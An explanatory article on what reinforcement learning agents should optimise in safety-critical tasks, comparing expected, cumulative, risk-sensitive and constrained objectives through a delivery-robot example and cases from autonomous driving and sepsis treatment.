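# What reinforcement learning agents should optimise in safety-critical tasks

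## What does a reinforcement learning agent maximise, and what makes a task critical?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the highest numerical score. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go, fly model helicopters and steer cars. After acting, the agent receives a number rather than being told which action was right, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that brought high numbers. People choose the rule that produces those numbers and whether to add them up over one run, over many runs, or over the whole time the agent spends learning. These choices affect little beyond the quality of play in a board game, but they help determine how much harm the agent does in tasks where a bad action can injure someone or wreck a machine.

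### Rewards, returns and policies

At any moment, a robot that delivers parcels is in some *state*, which includes its position, its battery level and whatever its sensors report. It takes an *action*, such as turning left, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. It can specify a single action or give each action a probability. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, in this case one delivery.

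Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard way to score an episode. If *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward that follows the *t*-th action and the episode lasts *T* actions, the episode return is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives after the eleventh action adds only about 35. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and practitioners also use it in tasks that end because it makes training easier.

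One policy can produce many different returns, since streets, weather and other people vary from run to run. The usual way to score a policy is therefore to average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]$$

Here π is the policy, and 𝔼 is the average over all the runs the policy can produce, weighted by their probability. This is the *expected return*, and the textbook goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy that maximises it.

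García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the literature has many names for the quantity an agent optimises, including "cumulative reward" and "return". The vocabulary causes a lot of confusion, so it helps to distinguish three quantities. The episode return is the score of a single run. The expected return is the average of that score for a fixed policy. The *cumulative return* is the sum of the episode returns from every episode the agent goes through while it learns the task that matters, including the early ones in which it performs poorly.

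### A robot with two routes

Suppose the delivery robot can reach an address in two ways. The short route gives an episode return of 100 with probability 0.98. With probability 0.02 the robot crashes, and the return is −1,000. The long route always gives 70. The robot makes one choice, at the depot, and receives one reward, so discounting plays no part. The expected returns are:

- short route: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = 98 − 20 = 78
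- long route: 1 × 70 = 70

An agent that maximises expected return takes the short route, and on average it crashes on one trip in fifty. The expected return includes the −1,000 for a crash, weighted by its probability, but the gains on the other trips outweigh it. Someone who finds this outcome unacceptable can argue that −1,000 is too small a penalty for a crash, or accept the figure and object to averaging it with the good trips.

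### Learning by trying things out

The robot starts without these numbers, so it has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Under one common rule, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise takes the action that has looked best so far. García and Fernández note that most exploration rules ignore risk, and that random exploration can lead an agent into states where it damages itself or things around it. A robot that relies on trial and error alone can learn that the short route is dangerous only by crashing on it.

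A *learning curve* plots the return against the number of episodes so far. Foglino, Christakou and Leonetti (2019) measure the return in two ways in *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning*. For some purposes, they count the return of every learning episode, including those with exploratory mistakes. For others, they pause learning at intervals, run the current policy several times without exploration, and average the returns. The second method measures how good the policy has become, but only the first includes what the agent lost while learning.

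Much of this learning takes place in a *simulator*, a computer model of the task in which a crash does no real damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit simulators with most of the field's successes. They also expect simulators to be inadequate for tasks that involve people or very complex systems, because a policy that works in a poor model may fail in the real environment. They think this will push developers towards training in the real world, where mistakes have real consequences.

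A *curriculum* is a sequence of practice tasks that prepares the agent for a final task. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, illustrate this with Quick Chess, a set of games for children. The first game has only pawns on a five-by-five board, the second adds the king, and the last is full chess. An artificial agent can carry over what it learned in one task by starting the next with its estimates of each action's return. Whether practice should count towards total training time depends on the setting. Designers often ignore it when the practice happens in a simulator.

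### What makes a task critical

Foglino, Christakou and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum Learning for Cumulative Return Maximization*, call a task *critical* if an agent must learn it on the job, where exploration is costly and so poor actions must be few. Their example is a controller that uses real energy while it learns to manage a home on a small electricity grid. For safety, a somewhat wider definition is more useful, in which a task is critical if poor actions, including those taken while learning, do serious or irreversible harm.

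"Costly" and "irreversible" describe different situations. Wasted electricity is costly, but savings in a later month can make up for it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that exceeding the limit on how much twisting force a robot's motors may apply, even once, can irreversibly damage the hardware. Ray and colleagues list other harms that an agent should not cause: physical injury by robots and vehicles, damage to a power grid by the system that manages it, and misleading answers to people who ask about a medical emergency.

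An agent can also cause harm either during learning or after deployment. While it learns, it tries actions at random and acts on poor estimates. After deployment, it may have stopped exploring, but its policy may still run risks that somebody finds intolerable. In the two-route example, a robot that trains on real streets and settles on the long route may crash many times while learning, but it won't crash once it has settled. A robot that trains entirely in simulation hurts nobody while it learns, but if it then settles on the short route, it will crash on about one trip in fifty for as long as it stays in service.

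Definitions of safe reinforcement learning differ on whether an agent must be safe during training, deployment or both. García and Fernández ask for safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify by being safe in either phase. Kushwaha and colleagues require the agent to satisfy its safety constraints in both. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a paper on controlling flexible bus routes, notes that the several formal meanings of "safety" have led to separate lines of research, and then adopts a narrower one. It counts an algorithm as safe if the policy it delivers has only a small, stated probability of performing worse on average than an agreed baseline. This definition places no limits on what happens during training.

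Evaluations have also tended to focus on the final policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the final policy's return and cost, where *cost* is a second signal, separate from reward, that counts harm or rule-breaking. García and Fernández describe an older example, a helicopter-control task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, in which the organisers scored entrants on performance after learning. The winner started its search from copies of error-free teacher policies, which probably prevented crashes during learning, but the scoring gave no direct credit for that.

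Ray and colleagues proposed also reporting harm during training, using the *cost rate*, which is the total cost the agent incurs in training divided by the number of steps it takes. They concede that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Eckel and colleagues similarly object that such totals hide how the violations occur. They illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost. On one, the agent spends eight steps in a row inside the forbidden zone. On the other, it touches the edge and retreats, never staying inside for more than three steps. They consider the longer stay more harmful and less informative, since an agent learns where a boundary lies by visiting it.

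Recent work often treats the two phases separately. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts safety violations during training, records how far into training 90% of them had occurred, and then tests the finished policies for reward and cost. Violations became much rarer late in training, as one would expect if most of the danger comes from the agent's early ignorance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tries to remove that early danger. Its method tracks cost during each episode and switches to a cautious existing policy when necessary to stay within a safety budget. The riskier experiments take place in a simulation that the agent has learned from its own data. The cautious policy earns less reward, so an agent that relies on it gives up some return for safety.

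### Objective, algorithm and metric

People can easily blame the wrong part of a learning system for bad behaviour. The *objective* is the quantity that training aims to maximise or minimise. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that tries to improve that quantity by changing the policy. The *metric* is the quantity people use to judge the result, and it may differ from the objective.

Such differences between what an agent maximises and what its designers measure are routine, even where safety is not at stake. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a common case, in which researchers train agents to maximise discounted reward but typically report the average return over the last several episodes.

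In safety-critical work, a reward function can score a dangerous outcome above a safe one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They could calculate the returns of two hypothetical scenarios for nine of the reward functions: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the scenario with the crash a higher return.

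The researchers then posed a choice much like the robot's, between the safe option of staying parked and the gamble of driving. For each of the nine reward functions, they estimated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. By these estimates, none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one came from a racing video game, where road standards hardly apply. An algorithm that maximised these rewards perfectly could still produce a dangerous car.

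Published results do not always show whether bad behaviour comes from the training or the objective. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely included rewards that served as hints, for instance for keeping to the centre of the lane. Only three of those eight reported the return that their policies earned. If a car from one of the other five collides too often, a reader cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or succeeded. A failure calls for more or better training, but if the algorithm succeeded, the objective has to change. The objective would also have to change for the robot on the short route if its designers asked for the highest expected return, because the short route already provides that and further training will not move the robot to the long one.

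Designers also tend to adjust the objective to suit the algorithm. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. A small collision penalty can help early in training, because under a large one an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that staying parked is better than driving, and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward that defines the task should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They would start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. This seems right for critical tasks, because a penalty reduced to help training may otherwise still be in use when the car reaches the road.

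García and Fernández divide safety methods into two groups. Some change the agent's objective, while others keep the objective and change how the agent explores, for example by letting a teacher give advice.

Designers of critical tasks can choose from four main families of objective. Expected return scores a policy by its average return across runs, and García and Fernández call it risk-neutral because it ignores how widely returns spread around that average. Cumulative return adds up what the agent earns in every episode while learning the final task, so mistakes during learning count against it. Risk-sensitive objectives give extra or exclusive weight to the worst outcomes, for instance by averaging only the worst 5% of runs, and they can favour the long route. Constrained objectives maximise expected return among policies that keep a separate measure of harm below a set limit.

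## Why is expected return the usual objective?

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) describes maximising the expected discounted sum of rewards as the most common way to specify an objective. Some researchers defend it by arguing that any sensible goal can be expressed this way. It is also much easier to compute with than most alternatives, and it approximates the average return an operator gets over many runs. Designers can also account for harm by giving it a large negative reward. Each of these arguments depends on conditions that a safety-critical task may not meet.

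### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the bolder proposal that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, arises from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from only a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had split the game into openings, tactics and endgames and given each its own objective. Silver and colleagues regard risk-sensitive and multi-objective methods as similar specialised solutions, which a general method of maximising reward would make unnecessary.

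Their proposal concerns the abilities an agent develops while it pursues some reward. The designer of a safety-critical task instead needs a reward that matches a particular goal, so Sutton's original hypothesis is the relevant one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when that hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a ranking of *histories*, which are records of everything the agent observed and did. The ranking also covers lotteries over histories, because a policy in an uncertain world produces a lottery. The paper then requires this ranking to satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to characterise rational choice under risk.

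- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent. "I can't compare these" is not an allowed answer.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
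- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

A ranking satisfies the first four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The averaging in expected return therefore follows from the axioms. These four alone still allow the utility of a step to depend on everything that came before it, so an agent might need a complete memory to work out its reward. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking satisfies all five exactly when its utility obeys

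$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *t* · *h* is the history *h* with step *t* placed in front of it. The reward *r*(*t*) depends on the latest step alone, which makes it a *Markov* reward. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language, and they give an efficient algorithm that builds the reward and the discount from the ranking.

The discount in this theorem can differ from step to step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar result with slightly different axioms. Preferences in ordinary tasks with a fixed discount satisfy these axioms, but so do some preferences that no fixed discount can reproduce. Using a single γ for the whole task is therefore a modelling choice, not a requirement of rationality.

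For the delivery robot, continuity means that at some crash probability on the short route, the operator would be indifferent between the two routes. With rewards of 100 for a fast delivery, 70 for a slow one and −1,000 for a crash, that probability is 30/1,100, or about 2.7%. An operator who would refuse the short route at its actual crash risk of 2% has therefore chosen rewards that do not match their preferences. The theorem guarantees only that suitable rewards exist for an operator who satisfies the axioms, and someone still has to find them.

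### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who only maximises reward. Alice may describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. Abel and colleagues found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward captures.

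Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. A simple example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. If always going north and always going east both earn the highest possible return, then so does going north from some squares and east from others, which the task forbids. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A Markov reward can make a set of policies optimal, and all others worse, only if the set consists of every policy that chooses freely from a list of allowed actions in each state. So no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

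These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, some sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Even where a suitable reward exists, the obvious one may be wrong. Abel and colleagues also used their algorithm to design a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They wanted either of two extremely cautious policies, which never step towards the fire or past it and rely on slips to make progress. An agent trained on the algorithm's reward learned one of these policies, while an agent trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned something slightly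 different. However, the algorithm needs a full description of the environment, and a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both, which is a problem for a robot that trains in a simulator and then works on a street.

Bowling and colleagues reply that tasks such as "always move in the same direction" violate the fifth axiom, because the value of a step depends on earlier steps. Adding information to the state often solves the problem. If the robot's state includes the direction of its first move, a Markov reward can penalise any move in a different direction.

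Limits on harm are harder to accommodate. Suppose the robot's operator wants the highest expected return but allows a crash rate of at most 1%. The short route breaks this limit, so the operator prefers the long one. Now suppose the operator tosses a coin before each trip and takes the long route on heads. If tails also means the long route, the expected return is 70. If tails means the short route, the expected return is 74 and the crash rate is exactly 1%, so the operator prefers the short route on tails. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

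*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective and risk-averse tasks, or certain "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. It concludes that the hypothesis fails, whereas *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) credits Bowling and colleagues with settling it. They disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a preference that breaks an axiom still counts as a goal. The answer matters little for safety-critical tasks, because regulators and customers do impose limits that break an axiom, and engineers have to meet them regardless.

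### Now plus later

The computational argument for expected return is stronger. Let *G<sub>t</sub>* be the return from the *t*-th action onwards. It splits into the next reward and everything after it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1}$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected return splits in the same way. Write *V*(*s*) for the highest expected return available from state *s*. Then

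$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \mid s, a \,\right]$$

where *r* is the reward that follows action *a*, and *s′* is the state it leads to. This is Bellman's equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the best action is the one with the highest average of "reward now" plus "best possible return later".

The split also explains why a best plan stays best as the agent carries it out. Suppose a plan were the best one from the depot, but the robot could do better from some junction that the plan sometimes reaches. Switching to the better continuation there would raise the "later" part without changing the "now" part, so the total would rise and the original plan could not have been the best.

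Suppose the robot makes two deliveries with γ = 1, and the operator replaces it after a crash. On the second trip, the short route is worth 78 and the long one 70 whatever happened on the first, so the robot can choose its second route without remembering how the first trip went. Having one trip left is therefore worth 78. On the first trip, the short route is worth 78 + 78 = 156 and the long one 70 + 78 = 148.

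Bellman's equation greatly reduces the work of finding the best policy. In a district with 20 junctions and four exits from each, there are more than a trillion (4<sup>20</sup>) policies that assign one exit to every junction. Using the equation, a program can instead compare the 80 pairs of junction and exit, repeating the sweep until the values settle. Many learning algorithms rely on the same split between immediate and future reward. After a single action, they shift their estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, without waiting for the episode to finish.

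Other objectives may not have this property. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. An agent that maximises expected return always takes the 1. This gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1. If the objective subtracts a penalty of more than two units of return per unit of variance, the second plan is better, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem but makes the state larger. Objectives based on the worst outcomes raise a similar difficulty.

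Subramani and colleagues examined this trade-off across 17 ways of specifying objectives, comparing the rankings of policies that each can produce. They compared rankings rather than single best policies because training often stops short of the optimum, and a useful objective should still rank a mediocre policy above a terrible one. The 17 include reward machines, which give the reward rule a small memory, and linear temporal logic, which scores a run by whether it satisfies a formula such as "always avoid the fire and eventually reach the goal". Each can express a task that the other cannot. The most expressive methods can produce every ranking that less expressive ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them efficiently in general. Expected return is popular partly because it has algorithms that work, even though it cannot express some goals.

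### Averages over many runs

An operator who sends the robot out every day cares about the total return, and over enough trips the average return per trip settles close to the expected return. After 100 trips, the short route has earned more than the long one if the robot has crashed no more than twice, which has a probability of about 68%. The probability that the short route is ahead rises to about 95% after 1,000 trips, and after 10,000 it is almost certain to be ahead. For a company with a thousand robots and the money to replace wrecked ones, the average is a good guide to its own finances, but a pedestrian hit by a robot does not share in the gains from the other trips.

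The argument fails if the trips can stop. Suppose the city withdraws the operator's permit after the first crash. On the short route, the service then lasts 50 trips on average and earns 50 × 78 = 3,900 in total. The long route passes that total on the 56th trip and continues to earn money after that.

A defender of expected return can answer that the operator averaged over the wrong unit. If an episode is the whole life of the service, a crash costs 1,000 and also every later delivery, and Bellman's equation takes both into account. The short route earns 8 more than the long one on the current trip, but carries a 2% risk of losing all later trips. The long route is therefore better whenever those later trips are worth more than 8/0.02 = 400. The robot takes the long route until six trips remain, then switches to the short one because the later trips are worth less than that. This answer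 is sound as far as it goes, but the robot may still endanger people nearby on its last six trips.

Redefining the episode does not help when gains multiply. Suppose an owner stakes the whole company on one venture after another, each with a 90% chance of doubling the company's value and a 10% chance of wiping it out. Each venture raises the expected value by 80%, so an owner who maximises it never stops. After 50 ventures, the probability that the company still exists is about 0.5%. The expected value is huge because, in those rare cases, the company's value has doubled 50 times. An owner with only one company has good reason not to use that average as a guide.

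### Putting a price on harm

An operator who thinks the robot crashes too often can keep expected return as the objective and raise the penalty for crashing. If a crash scores −*c*, the short route, with its 2% chance of a crash, has an expected return of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02*c*, or 98 − 0.02*c*. This falls below the long route's 70 once *c* exceeds 28/0.02 = 1,400, so the robot switches from always taking the short route to never taking it as the penalty passes 1,400. The policy therefore depends on the operator's choice of penalty, and the theory of expected return doesn't determine which penalty is right.

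The penalty at which the two routes have equal expected return also depends on the crash probability *p*, and equals 30/*p* − 100.

| Crash probability on the short route | Penalty at which the routes tie |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 |
| 1 in 50 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 29,999,900 |

If an operator sets the crash penalty at 1,500 to keep the robot off the short route, the robot will return to that route if the crash probability drops to 1 in 100. That may be the right response to a safer road, but it is wrong if the operator chose 1,500 only because it gave the desired behaviour, and never believed that a crash was exactly fifteen times as bad as a fast delivery is good.

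A very large penalty can stop the robot from making any deliveries. Suppose the long route also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. With a penalty of 100 million, a trip by the long route is worth about −30, so the robot does better by staying in the depot, where its return is 0. Real streets always carry some risk, so anyone who sends a robot out has accepted some trade-off between deliveries and crashes, even if they would rather not state it.

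*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to Silver and colleagues and argues against merging the objectives at all. An absolute priority, such as safety first with speed only as a tie-breaker, has no scalar equivalent in general. Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. For example, if one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both, one of the extreme policies will beat the compromise whatever weights the designer chooses. Tossing a coin between the extremes would average 5 for both, but every run would still be either very slow or very dangerous.

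Vamplew and colleagues also reverse the argument about generality. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists covers single rewards, but the reverse is not true. Keeping the entries separate also makes it easier to adjust to a new penalty. If the robot has learned that the short route brings 98 in deliveries and a 2% crash risk, and the operator raises the crash penalty to 2,000 after an accident, the robot can immediately recalculate the route's value as 98 − 40 = 58, so the long route is better. If it has learned only the combined figure of 78, it has to learn again from new rewards.

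### Survival as a reward

Medical researchers have had to assign numerical values to outcomes that include patients' deaths. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, and treating it requires a long series of decisions about fluids and drugs. In 2018, one team trained a treatment agent on intensive-care records, with a reward based on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission. Returns ranged from −100 to +100. Under this reward, a patient who recovers fully counts the same as one who survives with lasting damage.

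*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed reward for a narrower decision. In septic shock, doctors first raise blood pressure with norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin. The agent decided each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ failure score and the dose of norepinephrine, and γ was 0.99. The agent learned from the records of 3,608 patients. In the records of another 10,217, it would have started vasopressin in 87% of cases, while doctors did so in 31%. Where treatment matched the agent's advice, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for other differences between patients.

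Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined the reward weights. A death scored −20 and a reduction in the norepinephrine dose scored +1. They point out that the weights were not calibrated empirically and that the small rewards can accumulate hour by hour until they outweigh a death. Without discounting, 21 hourly reductions would be enough. Discounting can favour the small rewards further, because a death penalty in the 120th hour, the last that the study covered, counts as only about −6 when discounted to the first hour. Earlier trials had also shown that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so the agent may be rewarded partly for starting vasopressin, whether or not the patient lives.

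The study's checks gave mixed results. The agent's rule also scored better than the doctors' decisions on the death component alone, which is evidence against the worry that dose reductions explained the whole result. But when Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights for every component, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues note that equal weights make death matter even less, and would prefer a test where the small rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death. Neither version accounts for survivors' long-term mental or physical function, because the researchers had no data on it.

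All of this evidence comes from records of past treatment, and patients treated as the agent advised may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a more direct test, a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The trial compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other blood-pressure drugs is low with waiting until that dose is four times as high. Its primary outcome is death from any cause within 28 days, so a reduction in norepinephrine cannot offset a death on that measure.

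## Should the return earned while learning count?

Expected return measures how well one fixed policy performs. An agent that is still learning changes its policy between episodes, so its designers have to decide whether to count the poor early episodes against it. Foglino and colleagues argue that in a critical task these episodes should count, however good the final policy is.

### Adding up the learning episodes

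Researchers who design curricula had mostly compared them by *time-to-threshold*, the total training time an agent needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Foglino and colleagues object that this measure ignores how the agent behaves on the way. Suppose two agents learn the same task and earn these returns:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 300 |
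| Agent B | −50 | −50 | −50 | 0 | 100 | −50 |

Both agents first reach 100 in the fifth episode, so they tie on time-to-threshold, and they may even finish with the same policy. Anyone who had to pay for the episodes would still prefer agent A. Foglino and colleagues therefore maximise the expected cumulative return:

$$\mathcal{J} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

Here *G<sub>i</sub>* is the return of the *i*-th episode in the final task, and *N* is the number of episodes the agent spends there. The average is taken over randomness within each episode and in what the agent learned earlier. Foglino and colleagues leave practice in a simulator out of the sum because they treat it as effort already spent. They search for the best curriculum entirely in simulation, using several simulated versions of the final task to avoid fitting the curriculum to the quirks of one. The total they maximise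 is therefore a forecast of what the agent will earn in the real task.

The choice of *N* can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose a reckless agent earns −50 in each of its first 10 episodes and 100 in every later one, while a cautious agent earns 90 from the start. Over 100 episodes the cautious agent is ahead, with 9,000 against 8,500. The two tie at 150 episodes, and over 1,000 the reckless agent leads by 8,500. With a long enough horizon, the agent that ends with the higher expected return also has the higher cumulative return, and the early harm hardly affects the ranking. *N* should therefore match a real quantity, such as the number of trips a robot will make before its owner replaces it.

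### Learning regret

Theorists usually study the same quantity as a loss. Let *g* be a benchmark, normally the expected return of the best possible policy. *Learning regret* is the total shortfall from that benchmark:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(g - \mathbb{E}[G_i]\right) = Ng - \mathcal{J}$$

If *N* and *g* are fixed, *Ng* is a constant, so maximising cumulative return is the same as minimising learning regret. With *g* = 100, agent A has a regret of 500 − 300 = 200 and agent B has a regret of 500 + 50 = 550. Cumulative return is more practical to calculate because it doesn't require knowing *g*. Regret is more informative across tasks because a cumulative return of 300 may be excellent in one task and poor in another.

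Theorists can also define regret using scores other than expected return. In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) score each episode's policy by its worst outcomes, for instance by CVaR, the average return over a given fraction of the worst-performing runs, such as the worst 5%. They proved that their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the usual rate for expected return. They still add up the scores over episodes, so a dangerous policy that the agent uses only briefly has little effect on the total.

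The delivery robot example shows what learning regret adds. Suppose a crash scores −2,000, so that the short route has an average return of 58 and the long route 70. One robot tries the short route 10 times before it settles on the long one, and another tries it 200 times. Their final policies are identical, but the first robot crashes 0.2 times on average while learning and the second crashes four times. Over 1,000 trips, the expected cumulative return is 69,880 for the first robot and 67,600 for the second. The total therefore reflects the extra crashes, but only as a difference of about 3%.

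At the original crash score of −1,000, the robot minimises learning regret by taking the short route instead. That route is worth 78, so every trip by the long route adds 8 to the regret. A robot that takes the short route from the first day has no expected regret, yet it crashes about 20 times in 1,000 trips. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the given rewards, and that policy may be dangerous.

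### Good episodes can pay for a disaster

Cumulative return accounts for harm only through the reward. An agent that earns 80 in each of 100 episodes collects 8,000, and so does one that earns 100 in 99 episodes and −1,900 in the remaining one. The owner may well be indifferent between them if the −1,900 stands for a ruined motor, but if it stands for a serious injury, few people would accept that an extra 20 points in each of the other episodes made up for it.

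Foglino and colleagues' experiments contain such exchange rates. In their grid world, falling into a pit scores −2,500 and reaching the treasure scores 200, so 13 treasures more than make up for a fall. In their home energy task, failing to run an appliance on the days its owner asked for scores −200 and running it entirely on the building's own solar power scores 30, so seven such runs outweigh one failure. That trade-off seems reasonable for a washing machine, but the same arithmetic would apply if the appliance were a medical device.

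Counting the learning episodes therefore corrects one fault of judging only the final policy, but it doesn't settle how heavily to weigh harm against reward. A designer who doesn't want to set that weight can instead record *violation regret*, the harm above a permitted limit, summed over training.

### A low average can hide very bad runs

Expected learning regret is also an average over everything that could happen during learning. Most research on what this average leaves out uses the *multi-armed bandit*, a simple learning problem named after slot machines. In each of *T* rounds, the agent picks one of several options and receives a random reward, and its choice doesn't change the rewards available in later rounds. The robot's daily choice between two routes is a bandit with two options. The regret of a run, *R*, is the number of times the agent picked each inferior option multiplied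 by how far that option's average reward falls below the best option's, summed over all the inferior options.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that expected regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of *T*, for any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem in a given class. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm *optimised* if it achieves the slowest growth possible. They proved that for many continuous reward distributions, including the normal distribution, every optimised algorithm has

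$$P(R > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for values of *x* between any small power of *T* and a fixed fraction of *T*. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides agree in the long run, so the result ignores constant factors. As a rough illustration, suppose the relation were exact from *x* = 1 upwards and *T* were a million. The average regret would be only about 15, but one run in 1,000 would have a regret above 1,000, and one in 100,000 would have a regret above 100,000. An operator who disliked large losses and tracked the average of the *squared* regret would find it growing at least roughly in proportion to *T*.

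The cause is bad luck with the best option early on. KL-UCB, a standard optimised algorithm, works out the highest average reward that is still plausible for each option and picks the option with the highest figure. What counts as plausible widens slowly as the rounds go by, so the algorithm eventually gives a neglected option another chance. Suppose a crash scores −1,000 again, which makes the short route the better one on average, and suppose the robot's first few trips by that route all end in crashes. It will return to the short route only once a crash probability below about 2.7%, where the two routes tie, has become plausible again. In a simple version of KL-UCB that knows which scores are possible, this takes a long time:

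| Crashes on the first trips by the short route | Probability | Next attempt at the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 1 in 50 | around trip 40 |
| 2 out of 2 | 1 in 2,500 | around trip 1,360 |
| 3 out of 3 | 1 in 125,000 | around trip 49,300 |

Each further crash is 50 times less likely but makes the wait about 37 times longer. The probability of a long wait therefore falls only slightly faster than the wait grows.

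The opposite mistake, overrating an inferior option, corrects itself because the agent keeps picking that option and soon sees its true average. To cause large regret, the option would have to keep giving unusually high rewards for a number of rounds proportional to *T*, whereas underrating the best option takes only about log *T* unlucky rewards. Fan and Glynn proved that in runs with large regret, the agent's estimates of the inferior options are accurate, so the best option is the one it has misjudged.

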